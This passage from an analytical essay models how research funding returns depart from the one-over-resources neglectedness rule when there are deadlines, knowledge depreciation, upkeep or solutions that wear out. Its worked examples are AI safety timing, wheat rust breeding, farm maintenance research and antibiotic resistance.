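| 3% | 521 | 45% | 139 in a million | 102 in a million |
| 15% | 133 | 35% | 543 in a million | 107 in a million |
| 40% | 50 | 28% | 1,448 in a million | 9 in a million |

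New work also loses value over time. At a wear-out rate of 15% a year, a researcher-year keeps a fifth of its value after ten years, and work done more than about twelve years before the deadline adds less than it would if knowledge did not wear out. At 40% a year, work done ten years before the deadline is almost worthless. So a high wear-out rate makes a field more attractive to people working close to the deadline and less attractive to those working long before it.

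Nobody knows the rate well. The economist Zvi Griliches settled on 15%, and most researchers followed him, partly because the choice makes little difference to their estimates of how much research contributes to output. Hall estimated the rate from nearly 29,000 yearly observations of American manufacturing firms between 1974 and 2003. The firms' output implied a rate near zero, or even that old research gained value, while their market value implied 20% to 40%. For the field in the table, the first estimate gives an effective stock of 1,000 and the second gives 50 to 100. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) used a different method on ten research-intensive American industries and found rates above 15% in most of them. Pharmaceuticals had the lowest rate, and the car industry's was 73%.

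These are rates at which research stops earning profits for the firm that paid for it. When a competitor copies an invention, the inventor earns less, but the knowledge is just as useful. In the slides *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem*, Hall asks whether the rate for a whole economy should be lower than the private one. A funder who wants a problem solved, and doesn't mind who solves it, should probably use a lower rate too.

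Estimates of how fast AI safety research loses its value are only guesses. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a funder whose chance of success depends partly on the stock of safety research when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. They assume that this stock loses 3% of its value a year, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. They also guess that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. That implies a loss of 4% to 15% a year, faster than the 3% they assume for safety research as a whole, not all of which is about language models. Cook, who supplied the numbers, says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on an estimate.

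Staleness and growing difficulty can also be two descriptions of the same change. Suppose a new type of AI system makes half of all past safety results useless. A modeller could halve the past work in R or double D(T), but doing both would count the change twice. Either way, the chance of success falls by 5 percentage points, but halving past work doubles the value of a new researcher-year, while doubling D(T) leaves it unchanged. The modeller should halve past work if people who start now can avoid the loss, and double D(T) if their work would also achieve only half as much as before.

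### When nobody knows the date

T is often uncertain, and R differs for each possible date. The marginal chance is the average of 1/(R × w) over those dates, weighted by how likely each one is. Averaging R first and then taking one over the result gives too low an answer, because it understates how much extra work helps if the deadline comes early.

Suppose a new field does 100 researcher-years of work a year, and its deadline is equally likely to come after 5 years or after 25. R, the total work done by the deadline, will be either 500 or 2,500 researcher-years, with an average of 1,500. The average of 1/R is 1/833, so extra work at the start is worth 1.8 times as much as the average total suggests. Five-sixths of that value comes from the early date. If spending instead grows at a rate of 0.15 a year, the two totals are about 745 and 27,700. The early date then accounts for 97% of the value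 of extra work at the start, and calculating that value from the average R understates it almost tenfold.

The calculation fails for very close dates. A new field with a deadline next week would have a tiny R, which makes the returns look enormous, but less work than a × G(T) cannot succeed. Returns should count as zero for dates that leave R below this minimum, because they would otherwise dominate the average.

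Ord later added a note to his essay crediting Cotton-Barratt with this argument for doing some specific research early, in case a risk arrives sooner than expected.

### AI soon or AI later

Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) applies the argument to AI safety. He compares work for a world in which AI reaches roughly human level within 20 years of 2015 (AI-soon) with work for a world in which it takes 20 to 70 years (AI-later). To find how much more valuable a little extra work on AI-soon is, he multiplies three ratios: the probability of AI-soon to that of AI-later, the relevance of present work on AI-soon to that of present work on AI-later, and the total work AI-later will receive before its deadline to the total for AI-soon. He leaves differences in w out of the simple version because, as in his 2014 essays, they make little difference to the answer.

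He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Estimates in 2015 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, AI-soon to AI-later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, AI-soon to AI-later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, AI-later to AI-soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done by 2015, AI-later to AI-soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

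Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, so extra work on AI-soon is about three times as valuable as extra work on AI-later, even though AI-later is four to five times as likely.

In this first model, present work doesn't affect how much work others do later. In his second model, present work attracts more. Total work on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who raises the total by 1% today also raises it by 1% at every later date. The comparison then depends on the work done so far and not on the date of the deadline. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on AI-later is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on AI-soon.

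The second model restores the original one-over-resources rule, with R as past work. So for a problem with a deadline, judging neglectedness by past spending is right if new work draws in later work in proportion. In his 2014 essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt noted that new work could also reduce later work, since other funders may put in less once the best opportunities have gone. If each extra researcher-year displaces half a researcher-year of other work, it is worth half as much.

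The estimates are too rough to settle which case deserves more work. In the first model, work on AI-soon is about an eighth as valuable as work on AI-later if every question gets its lowest answer, and about 150 times as valuable if every question gets its highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that switching from one colleague's numbers to another's might reverse the conclusion. He concludes that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and tentatively that AI-soon deserved more attention than it was getting. He suggests it was neglected partly because people hate looking silly, and someone who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will usually seem to have wasted that time.

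These numbers all reflect what a few people believed in 2015. They put the line between soon and later at 2035, and opinion has moved a long way since 2015. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against early dates, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may be hedging against them too much. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

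Cotton-Barratt's comparison also assumes that success is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) drops that assumption. It estimates that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth 29% or 54% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did so by 2027. These adjustments are small beside a tenfold difference in R, and the note says its ranking of the dates might have been different on another day. Its practical advice depends more on how quickly people can put resources to use. It advises experienced researchers who can start immediately to favour the early dates, and funders to favour dates nearer 2035, because building organisations that can spend large sums well takes time.

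### Where the deadline argument breaks down

Cotton-Barratt mentions breaking a cipher to read a single message, with no further use for the technique. If the message concerns an event on a known date, the deadline argument applies fully. Nobody needs the solution after that date, the codebreakers' work doesn't change the date, and the sender can't strengthen the encryption of a message already sent. Few problems have all three features.

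Many solutions must keep working after the deadline T. If one must last ten years beyond T with no further work, the target is D(T + 10), which is still a single unknown number. At g = 0.25, the chance of success falls by another 18 percentage points, and the marginal chance stays at 1/(R × w). But if the solution must last indefinitely and the difficulty grows without limit, no amount of work done by T is enough.

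Usually people keep working after T and have to meet the difficulty again at later dates, so no single R describes the problem. Suppose effort starts at 100 researcher-years a year and grows at a rate of 0.35, difficulty grows at a rate of 0.25, and the team has to meet it in both year 4 and year 10. R/G is 321 in year 4 and 753 in year 10, so year 4 is the harder test. An extra researcher-year before year 4 adds 83 in a million to the chance of passing both tests, and one after year 4 adds nothing. Applying the rule to the total effort by year 10 would give 8 in a million whether the extra researcher-year came before or after year 4.

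The work can also change T. Suppose the deadline is the day AI reaches a certain level of capability, and the difficulty depends on that level and not on the calendar. A field of 100 researchers loses one researcher-year of work if the deadline comes four days sooner, so an extra researcher-year of safety research that also helps AI companies reach that level four days sooner achieves nothing overall. For a field of 1,000 researchers, nine hours is enough to cancel the benefit. Cook and Corlouer treat the arrival date as independent of spending and list this among their model's limitations. They also point out that heavy spending on AI safety may draw attention to AI and speed up investment in its capabilities. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom examines what the best date would be, using models that include progress in safety. Anyone who can influence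 the date needs to count the work gained or lost by moving it, as well as the work they add directly.

Finally, somebody may raise D(T) in response to the work, as attackers do when computer defences improve. The rule then holds only if they learn of the work too late to react before the deadline. Criminals can't plan around a new defence that a bank keeps secret until the day of an attack, but if the bank announces it a year ahead, they have a year to look for a way round it. In that case D(T) rises along with R, and 1/(R × w) overstates the value of another unit of work.

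## Upkeep: research needed only to stay level

Wheat breeders have no deadline, but they spend part of their budget on upkeep every year. A funder who ignores upkeep will misjudge how far the field is likely to get and how much one more researcher would help.

### Subtracting upkeep

If upkeep takes c units of effort a year, the difficulty at time t is

D(t) = D0 + ct.

Difficulty now rises by the same absolute amount every year, however hard the problem was at the start. The formulas below, worked out here without a published source, also assume that the field spends a constant r a year and that old work keeps its absolute amount. After T years the field has done rT units of work and needs D0 + cT, so it has succeeded if (r − c)T is at least D0. With the usual log-uniform prior,

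chance of success after T years = ln((r − c)T/a) / w

marginal return to yearly spending = 1 / ((r − c) × w).

Both formulas hold when (r − c)T lies between a and b. The marginal return is the gain from employing one more researcher in each of the T years. Without upkeep it would be 1/(r × w), so upkeep multiplies it by r/(r − c).

If 80 of a field's 100 researchers are busy with upkeep, then 800 of the 1,000 researcher-years it works in a decade go to upkeep. With the usual range of one to a million researcher-years for D0, the other 200 give a 38% chance of success. Hiring ten more researchers raises the number available for progress from 20 to 30, which adds 2.9 percentage points. Against a fixed target, the same ten people would add only 0.7 points, because they would enlarge the effective workforce by a tenth instead of half. Although the field has 100 researchers, its prospects are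 the same as those of a field of 20 working on a fixed target.

If the field had only 60 researchers, hiring ten more would achieve nothing. A workforce of exactly 80 would also have no chance, and adding ten people to it would raise the chance to 33%, since they would do the first 100 researcher-years that count. (Strictly, r has to exceed c by a/T, which is a tenth of a researcher here. If even the easiest version of the problem needed 1,000 researcher-years, the field would need 100 people above upkeep to have any chance within ten years.)

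Any constant budget above c will eventually solve the problem, unlike a constant budget set against exponential growth, but it may take a long time. A problem with D0 = 1,000 takes the 100 researchers 50 years instead of 10.

### When nobody knows the upkeep

Funders rarely know c. Suppose it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. Averaging the chance of success over those values and taking the slope gives

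marginal return for r below C = ln(rT/a) / (C × w)

marginal return for r above C + a/T = ln(r/(r − C)) / (C × w).

Below C, returns rise with the size of the field. A small field probably can't cover its upkeep, in which case an extra researcher adds nothing. As the field grows, the chance that it can cover its upkeep rises slightly faster than the value of an extra researcher falls. Above C, the field certainly covers its upkeep, and returns diminish. When r is many times C, the second formula is close to 1/(r × w), the ordinary one-over-resources rule.

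The table shows how many percentage points ten more researchers add to the chance of success within ten years.

| Researchers now | No upkeep | Upkeep of 80 | Upkeep unknown, from 0 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 33.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 190 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Unknown upkeep still lowers the chance of success overall, from 50% to 21% over ten years for a field of 100 researchers. But it makes growth more valuable for a field of that size, and it removes the sudden jump at 80.

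A funder who follows the neglectedness heuristic can therefore choose the wrong field, as can also happen when difficulty grows exponentially. Suppose one field has 50 researchers and an upkeep of 60, and another has 500 researchers and an upkeep of 490. The heuristic favours the first by ten to one. But one more researcher in the first field achieves nothing, while one more in the second adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success within ten years, five times what the same person would add to a field of 50 with no upkeep. Even if both upkeep figures could be wrong by 10% in either direction, an extra researcher would still add about 0.5 points in the second field and nothing in the first.

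### American farms in a warming climate

Farming offers the best measurements of upkeep, because governments have recorded both research spending and harvests for generations. *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines* (Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much more public research American farming needs to make up for climate change. It appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in March 2025.

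One model measures farming's success by total factor productivity, the ratio of everything farms produce to everything they use. It explains changes in productivity since the mid-twentieth century by the weather and a stock of knowledge, estimated from records of public research spending that begin in 1888. A dollar of research adds to this stock for up to 50 years, with the largest effect around the 30th. The stock must grow by about 2% to raise productivity by 1%. Heat above 25°C lowers productivity, and 3°C of warming would lower it by more than 10%.

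When the team added climate projections to these estimates, they found that climate change would lower productivity in 2050 by 7.8% to 13.1%, depending on the scenario. To offset that loss, the stock of knowledge would have to be 17% to 28% larger. Public research spending, now about $5 billion a year, grew by 0.5% a year between 1970 and 2020. It would have to grow by 5.2% to 7.8% a year from 2021 to 2050, at a total extra cost of $208 billion to $434 billion.

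A fixed increase of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year would also work, according to *Large-scale investment in research needed to maintain U.S. agriculture*, from Stanford's Center on Food Security and the Environment. Over thirty years that comes to between $66 billion and $114 billion, less than a third of the cost of the growing budget. The growing budget costs more because so much of it comes late. It would reach roughly $23 billion to $48 billion a year by 2050, and most of that money would raise productivity only after 2050. Ortiz-Bobea still prefers the growing budget because it is more incremental.

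The delay also makes upkeep more expensive than the simple formula suggests. In the long run, an extra $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion a year would hold the stock at the level needed for 2050. The fixed increase has to be more than twice as large because only about two-fifths of a research dollar's effect arrives within thirty years (estimated here by comparing the two sets of figures). A field with such long lags can fall below upkeep well before anyone notices. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues find that most of the damage from the past few decades of stagnant spending has yet to appear in productivity.

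This money would not make farms more productive than they are today. In the Associated Press article *Scientists shielding farming from climate change need more public funding*, Ortiz-Bobea compares the extra research to pedalling harder into a headwind to keep the same speed. Meanwhile, he and other experts have seen field trials stop and postdoctoral jobs disappear as the Trump administration paused or closed research programmes.

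The amounts needed depend heavily on how much research raises productivity. Other studies that isolate public research find that each 1% added to the research stock raises productivity by about 0.3%, not 0.5%. At 0.3%, the stock would have to be roughly 31% to 60% larger by 2050 (calculated here from the same climate losses).

The study's equation has no threshold. The logarithm of productivity rises with the logarithm of the stock, so one more unit of knowledge has a proportional effect of about 0.5 divided by the existing stock, which is a one-over-resources rule. Climate change lowers productivity without changing this slope, just as multiplying a problem's difficulty by eight left the value of the next researcher-year unchanged. A budget too small to offset the whole loss therefore still offsets part of it. However, the team assumed this smooth relationship before fitting it to the data,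 so the good fit is only weak evidence against a threshold.

### Measuring maintenance research

Agricultural economists call this kind of work maintenance research. It replaces knowledge that is no longer useful because pests, climate or markets have changed, and so keeps productivity from falling. Productivity-enhancing research aims to raise productivity above its previous level.

Adusei and Norton made the first attempt to measure the share of maintenance in agricultural research with a 1986 survey. *Evaluation of the importance and magnitude of agricultural maintenance research* (1987) describes the questionnaires, which asked scientists at the state agricultural experiment stations for their budgets and the percentage of their effort that went to maintenance. The average was roughly a third, with significant differences between commodities. *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance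 Research Rising?* (2009) reports a follow-up survey from 2008, which found that maintenance had grown from about 35% to 41% of research on particular commodities and made up 29% of other agricultural research. *Is the share of agricultural maintenance research rising in the United States?* (Sparger, Norton and colleagues, 2013) puts the overall share at about 40%.

Taken at face value, a share of 40% means that r is two and a half times c. The marginal return to spending is then 1.7 times what the one-over-resources rule predicts, and Congress would have to cut the budget by 60% to bring it down to the upkeep level. So the rule needs a moderate correction for upkeep in American farm research as a whole, but the correction could be much larger for a single crop.

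The surveys measured what scientists spend on maintenance, which may be less than staying level requires. If a field neglects part of its upkeep, the measured share will be low just when the need is high. Sparger and colleagues suspect that growing reliance on money from outside a scientist's state may draw research away from maintenance, while climate change may increase the need for it. The survey answers also depend on scientists' own judgment. In the 1987 work, production data showed signs that old research was losing value for some commodities, but most of the results were not statistically significant.

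Evaluations can also miss the benefits of maintenance. Marasas, Smale and Singh (2003) point out in *The economic impact of productivity maintenance research* that many studies of agricultural research count only gains in output and assume that output would have stayed constant without research. On that assumption, a team that spends ten years preventing a decline has achieved nothing. They cite work on South African livestock suggesting that studies which leave out the effects of disease underestimate the returns to research by at least 50%. A funder who looks only at recent progress will likewise undervalue fields with high upkeep.

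### Wheat rust and the Red Queen

Rusts are fungi that infect the stems and leaves of wheat, and new strains keep overcoming the resistance of existing varieties. Philip Pardey, an economist at the University of Minnesota, compares the position of wheat breeders to a scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* in which the Red Queen tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

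In the upkeep formula, r is a field's research spending and c is its upkeep, the spending it needs only to stay level. A field that spends twice its upkeep gets twice the marginal return that the one-over-resources rule predicts. The multiple is far larger when spending is just above upkeep.

In *The Red Queen and the Hard Reds* (2002), a study of American wheat between 1800 and 1940, the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode argue that insects, diseases and weeds would have caused yields to plummet if farmers had not kept replacing their varieties and changing their methods. They attribute roughly half of the growth in labour productivity between 1839 and 1909 to such biological innovation, whereas the usual account credited machinery with nearly all the productivity growth before the 1930s.

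Pardey estimated that the three main wheat rusts (stem, stripe and leaf) destroy at least 15 million tonnes of wheat a year, worth about $2.9 billion. According to the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center's *Tackling wheat rust diseases requires $108 million a year, study shows*, he concluded that the world should spend $108 million a year on rust research in perpetuity, or about 51 cents per hectare of wheat. He denies that any amount of money can "solve" rust, because "the actual solution sows the seeds of its own destruction". A resistant variety favours fungi that can overcome its resistance, so the resistance is eventually lost.

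He therefore objects to funding rust research through fixed-term projects. His example is the Borlaug Global Rust Initiative, which aims to wipe out Ug99, a dangerous strain of stem rust. Down To Earth's *Dust off the rust* describes it as a five-year, $26 million effort, or about $5 million a year. Pardey and his colleagues had estimated that stem rust alone justified $51 million a year, which CIMMYT says is double what the world had invested in recent decades.

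Pardey describes $108 million as enough to keep up with rust, but he calculated it as the amount of research that is economically justified, so it isn't a measure of c in the formula. *Multi-peril pathogen risks to global wheat production* (2022), from Pardey's department, estimates how much wheat five fungal diseases destroy and calculates that a research budget of between $350 million and $974 million a year would earn a return of 10% a year by preventing those losses. Such figures depend on the value of the crop, so if the price of wheat doubled, the justified budget would rise even if the fungi evolved no faster. Breeders might be able to stay level for much less, or they might need more than the crop is worth.

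### A threshold or gradual losses?

Stem-rust research was worthwhile at about half the budget that economists recommend, so that budget is not a threshold below which spending on wheat rust is useless. Down To Earth reports the economists' estimate that without stem-rust research and the control it made possible, the world would have lost an extra 6.2 million tonnes of wheat a year between 1961 and 2009. At the price implied by Pardey's figures for all three rusts, that wheat is worth about $1.2 billion a year. The research that helped save it cost about $25 million a year. These figures are rough and come from different years, but even a large error in them would leave a high return.

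The harvest would also not have collapsed without the research. The 6.2 million tonnes are 1.3% of world production. Marasas and colleagues assumed that leaf rust destroys less than 10% of the yield of even fully susceptible varieties in an average year, in every growing environment they studied. They valued CIMMYT's resistance breeding by comparing the actual losses of its varieties with what fully susceptible ones would have lost. Each dollar spent on research returned $27 over the whole programme.

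Some varieties get their resistance from one or a few genes that work against specific strains. This resistance can be strong, but the fungus may overcome it quickly, as happened before a severe epidemic in north-western Mexico in 1976 and 1977. Other varieties combine several genes that each partly protect against many strains. They suffer more infection than a variety whose specific resistance still works, but their protection appears to last longer. CIMMYT has favoured this second kind, which allows a breeding programme to fall behind somewhat without losing all protection.

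Losses can still be abrupt in a single place and year. The United States lost a fifth of its wheat to rust in 1935, and less than 0.5 per cent in the more recent year that Pardey used for comparison. If a country plants one variety with one resistance gene, a new strain could suddenly take it from full protection to none. Across thousands of fields, many varieties and several decades, these sudden falls happen at different times and average out into a gradual loss. Similarly, in the calculation with unknown upkeep, averaging over many values of c smooths out the sharp threshold that each value has.

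The formula D0 + ct also overstates how much work a field needs to catch up after falling behind. Under this formula, missed upkeep accumulates, so a field that is 20 researchers short for ten years must make up 200 researcher-years before it can progress. In wheat breeding, the backlog is probably smaller. If new strains would have defeated three successive varieties during those ten years, breeders who resume work need only one variety that resists current strains, not the three they didn't produce.

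When losses are gradual, a field below upkeep can be a very good place to spend money. Suppose complete neglect causes a loss of L a year, and each unit of research prevents an equal part of that loss until spending reaches c, the upkeep level. Every unit up to that level then saves L/c, including the first. If breeders deal with the most destructive strains first, the earliest units save even more, and the neglectedness heuristic works well. There is again a threshold when partial success has no value. An attempt to wipe out Ug99 fails if the strain survives anywhere it can spread from, and a company that has migrated nine-tenths of its code still can't switch off its old servers.

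## Solutions that wear out: antibiotics

A new antibiotic can be completely successful when doctors first prescribe it, curing infections that older drugs no longer cure. But resistant bacteria then spread until it stops working, and researchers have to find another drug. A funder can therefore judge progress better by how much of the time doctors have at least one drug that works than by the date of the first success.

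### A stock of drugs that fail one by one

Suppose useful drugs against some infection arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. Each then fails at the wear-out rate δ, independently of the others, so the average drug lasts 1/δ years. A drug that arrived s years ago still works with probability e^(−δs). Adding up these probabilities over all past arrivals gives

average number of working drugs = λ/δ.

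The actual number varies by chance around this average. In the long run it follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, so

chance of having no working drug = e^(−λ/δ).

Queueing theorists use the same formulas for customers who arrive at random and leave after a while. There is no published source for applying them to research spending, as this section does, or for the resulting numbers.

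If a new drug arrives every five years on average (λ = 0.2) and works for ten (δ = 0.1), doctors have two working drugs on average but none 13.5% of the time. These gaps last five years on average and begin about every 37 years. Doubling λ raises the average to four drugs and cuts the chance of having none to 1.8%. The gaps then last two and a half years on average and begin about every 137 years.

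These formulas do not include total past work, the R of the one-over-resources rule. With δ = 0.1, a field that found twenty drugs in the 1950s and none since is in almost the same position as one that never found any. To judge how neglected such a field is, a funder should look at the field's spending over the past decade or two.

Antibiotics sometimes fail together. Suppose new drugs arrive in pairs that work in the same way, so a single change in the bacteria defeats both. With one pair every ten years, doctors still have two working drugs on average, but the chance of having none is 37%, compared with 13.5% when drugs arrive and fail separately. A count of available drugs can therefore understate the risk of running out when most of them work in the same way.

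*A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management* (McClure and Day, 2014) presents a similar model but assumes that drugs held in reserve don't wear out. Doctors in the model use one drug at a time and switch when resistance to it passes a threshold, such as 10% of treatments failing for malaria. From historical data on antimalarials, McClure and Day estimate that a new drug arrives every 8.3 years on average and lasts five years. With these figures, doctors in the model have an effective drug 60% of the time, compared with 45% under the Poisson formula (both percentages calculated here).

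The two models differ even more when drugs arrive faster than they fail. With λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the reserve in McClure and Day's model grows without limit, and in the long run doctors almost never run out. Real practice lies between the models, since doctors use many antibiotics at once but hold some back. How close it comes to the more hopeful model depends on whether drugs held in reserve stay effective.

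### What more spending buys

Suppose that arrivals are proportional to spending and that 500 researcher-years produce one drug on average. A permanent staff of r researchers then keeps an average of r/50 drugs working when δ = 0.1. Each additional researcher adds the same amount to that average, however large the staff already is. The chance of having at least one working drug behaves differently:

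gain in that chance from one more researcher = (1/50) × e^(−r/50).

When the research staff is very small, the return from adding another researcher is nearly constant. Once the staff is large enough that doctors usually have a working drug, that return falls exponentially as the staff grows, because most new drugs arrive while an older one still works.

Discovery may instead have logarithmic returns. Suppose ten researchers find nothing and each tenfold increase in staff adds 0.2 drugs a year, so that 100 researchers again produce one every five years. With r researchers, adding one more raises the average number of working drugs by 0.87/r, which follows the one-over-resources rule. The gain in the chance of having at least one working drug equals this figure multiplied by the chance of having none, which shrinks as the staff grows. That gain is therefore proportional to 1/r^1.87, so each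 doubling of the staff divides it by 3.7, while the gain in the average number of drugs is divided by 2.

| Permanent staff | Chance of a working drug, proportional arrivals | Added by one more researcher | Chance of a working drug, logarithmic arrivals | Added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39% | 12,131 in a million | 55% | 15,676 in a million |
| 50 | 63% | 7,358 in a million | 75% | 4,293 in a million |
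| 100 | 86% | 2,707 in a million | 86% | 1,176 in a million |
| 200 | 98% | 366 in a million | 93% | 322 in a million |
| 400 | 99.97% | 7 in a million | 96% | 88 in a million |

With proportional arrivals, the one-over-resources rule overstates how much the return falls when a small field grows and understates it when a large field grows. Under the rule, doubling the number of researchers always halves the return, but going from 25 to 50 lowers it by 39% and going from 200 to 400 lowers it by 98%. The rule switches from overstating the fall to understating it when doctors have about 0.7 working drugs on average.

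A second drug is useful to a patient who is allergic to the first, so the benefit of each new drug probably falls more slowly than the amount it adds to the chance of having at least one. For a funder who cares about both the average and that chance, returns would decline, but less steeply than in the table.

### One grant or a permanent budget

A foundation that funds the proof of a theorem never has to fund it again. Suppose it instead gives 500 researcher-years to the field of 100 researchers in the proportional case. This produces an average of one extra drug, which works for ten years on average. If that drug arrives immediately, the chance of having no working drug drops from 13.5% to 5.0%, then rises to 9.4% after ten years and 11.8% after twenty.

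The foundation could instead employ 50 extra researchers. After ten years it would have used the same 500 researcher-years, and the chance of having no working drug would be 7.2%. If it kept them on, the chance would level off at 5.0%. The two plans are equally efficient, since each uses 50 researcher-years to provide one extra working drug for a year. They differ in when they provide protection, and under either plan the protection fades after funding ends.

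A solution that wears out is also worth less. For a funder who discounts future benefits at 2% a year, a permanent solution is worth 50 years of its annual benefit. A solution that fails at a rate of 10% a year is worth only 8.3 years of its annual benefit, so the funder should be willing to pay a sixth as much for it.

*Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* (Gargate, Laws and Rahman, 2025) puts the time from an antibiotic's discovery to its launch at about 13 years. If a government increases funding for antibiotic development only after the last drug has failed, patients may have to wait that long to benefit.

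### Why antibiotics fail

According to Gargate and colleagues, bacteria resist antibiotics in four main ways: they make enzymes that destroy or alter the drug, change the molecule it targets, keep it out, or pump it back out. Gram-negative bacteria have an extra outer membrane that makes them especially hard for antibiotics to penetrate.

In a large population, a few bacteria may carry a defence against an antibiotic, through a chance mutation or a gene picked up from other bacteria. It gives them little advantage until somebody uses the drug. The drug then kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply and spread to other patients. Kennedy and Read (2017) recount in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* that most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* from British hospitals were resistant to penicillin six years after its introduction.

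Research does not itself make antibiotics wear out. Doubling the number of chemists looking for antibiotics would not expose more hospital bacteria to any drug. The response elasticity, alpha, is therefore close to zero for research, although the prescriptions that follow a discovery do put pressure on bacteria. δ depends on how widely people use each drug, so it is not a constant.

Misuse of antibiotics speeds up resistance, but avoiding misuse would not stop it. *The ESKAPE Challenge*, a review of resistance in common hospital bacteria, describes resistance as partly a consequence of successful medicine, since even appropriate treatment favours resistant strains when given on a large scale. Doctors also account for only part of antimicrobial use, as farm animals receive an estimated 73% of all antimicrobials worldwide (Nguyen, Mayne and Taylor-Robinson, 2026, *From discovery to preparedness*).

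Antibiotics might also lose some of their effectiveness because of drugs that have nothing to do with treating infections. *E. coli* became resistant in the laboratory when exposed to drugs that doctors do not use as antibiotics, according to *Nonantibiotic-driven evolution reveals rare but predictable routes to broad antibiotic resistance*. The experiment covered 21 such drugs, all chosen because they have some effect on bacteria, and 19 antibiotics.

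### Resistance before a drug reaches the market

Researchers can watch resistance evolve by growing bacteria in a range of drug concentrations. Each day they start a new round with survivors from the highest concentration that allowed growth. *Combination therapy delays antimicrobial resistance after adaptive laboratory evolution of Staphylococcus aureus* describes a 42-day experiment of this kind, with three separately evolved strains for each treatment. The concentration of rifampicin needed to stop growth rose more than 128,000-fold within a week. By the end, the concentration needed had risen up to 1,024-fold for ciprofloxacin and eightfold for vancomycin. Half of the vancomycin increase disappeared after the researchers froze the bacteria and grew them again.

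A group in Szeged, Hungary, has run such experiments on new antibiotics. According to Healthcare in Europe's *New antibiotics can develop resistance before even hitting the market*, two of the group's studies covered 18 drugs, some already on sale and others still in development, and five species of bacteria that cause major hospital infections. Bacteria could develop resistance to the drugs before doctors used them widely.

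In one of these studies, from 2025, Lejla Daruka, Csaba Pál and colleagues compared new drugs with older ones in four bacterial species, using both sensitive strains and strains that already resisted several drugs. Micro-Bites' *Antibiotic Resistance Potential of ESKAPE Pathogens* (2025) reports that they ranked the candidates on a combined measure of resistance and found large differences. Drugs that attack the bacterial membrane seemed less prone to resistance than tetracyclines or topoisomerase inhibitors, which interfere with enzymes that handle DNA. The membrane drugs still need to become more effective.

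The other study, *Antibiotic candidates for Gram-positive bacterial infections induce multidrug resistance* (Martins, Judák and colleagues, 2025), tested unmarketed drugs on *S. aureus*. Resistance generally evolved readily, except to a compound called SCH79797. That compound is also one of three candidates in *Exploring the principles behind antibiotics with limited resistance*, also from Szeged, that both damage the membrane and block a second process in the cell. Resistance to all three was limited in several dangerous species. The researchers had predicted that attacking two targets would limit resistance only if one of them was the membrane.

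These experiments are a poor guide to how many years a drug will remain effective, because bacteria in a dish face no immune system and a mutant that thrives there may spread poorly between patients. But the results are evidence against the assumption that an antibiotic keeps its full effectiveness until it is used. Martins and colleagues also found cross-resistance, in which bacteria that adapt to one drug become harder to kill with another. Use of an old antibiotic could therefore make a related new one less effective before its launch. In that case, the Poisson model would fit practice better than McClure and Day's.

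### The state of the pipeline

The World Health Organization (WHO) regularly counts the antibacterial agents in clinical trials. Its *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) has a cut-off date of 15 February 2025. CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics* reports that the count fell from 97 in 2023 to 90. WHO considers only 15 innovative, based on features such as a new class, a new target or no known cross-resistance. Five work against at least one of the bacteria that WHO ranks as critical.

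The fall in the pipeline came entirely from traditional antibiotics, which dropped from 57 to 50, while alternatives, such as viruses that infect bacteria, stayed at 40. Gargate and colleagues report 12 innovative agents for 2023, four of which worked against a critical bacterium. That group then grew slightly, so the pipeline shrank without becoming less innovative. Between the two counts, regulators approved four agents and developers withdrew ten, which implies that only about seven new ones entered trials.

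The 2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark, from the Access to Medicine Foundation, looks more alarming. It assesses 25 companies, seven of them large research-based firms. *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* (Sabiiti, 2026) reports that the number of projects at the large companies fell by 35%, from 92 in 2021 to 60 in 2026. That figure covers only large companies; the worldwide pipeline shrank by 7% in two years, by WHO's count. Eight small and medium-sized firms now account for almost a quarter of the projects in the Benchmark, according to *AMR Benchmark Finds Progress Against Superbugs but Urges Faster Action* (Ezeobi, 2026).

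Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026* (2026) lists seven innovative drug projects in late development. Regulators have approved one of them, gepotidacin, as the first new class of oral antibiotic for uncomplicated urinary infections in nearly 30 years.

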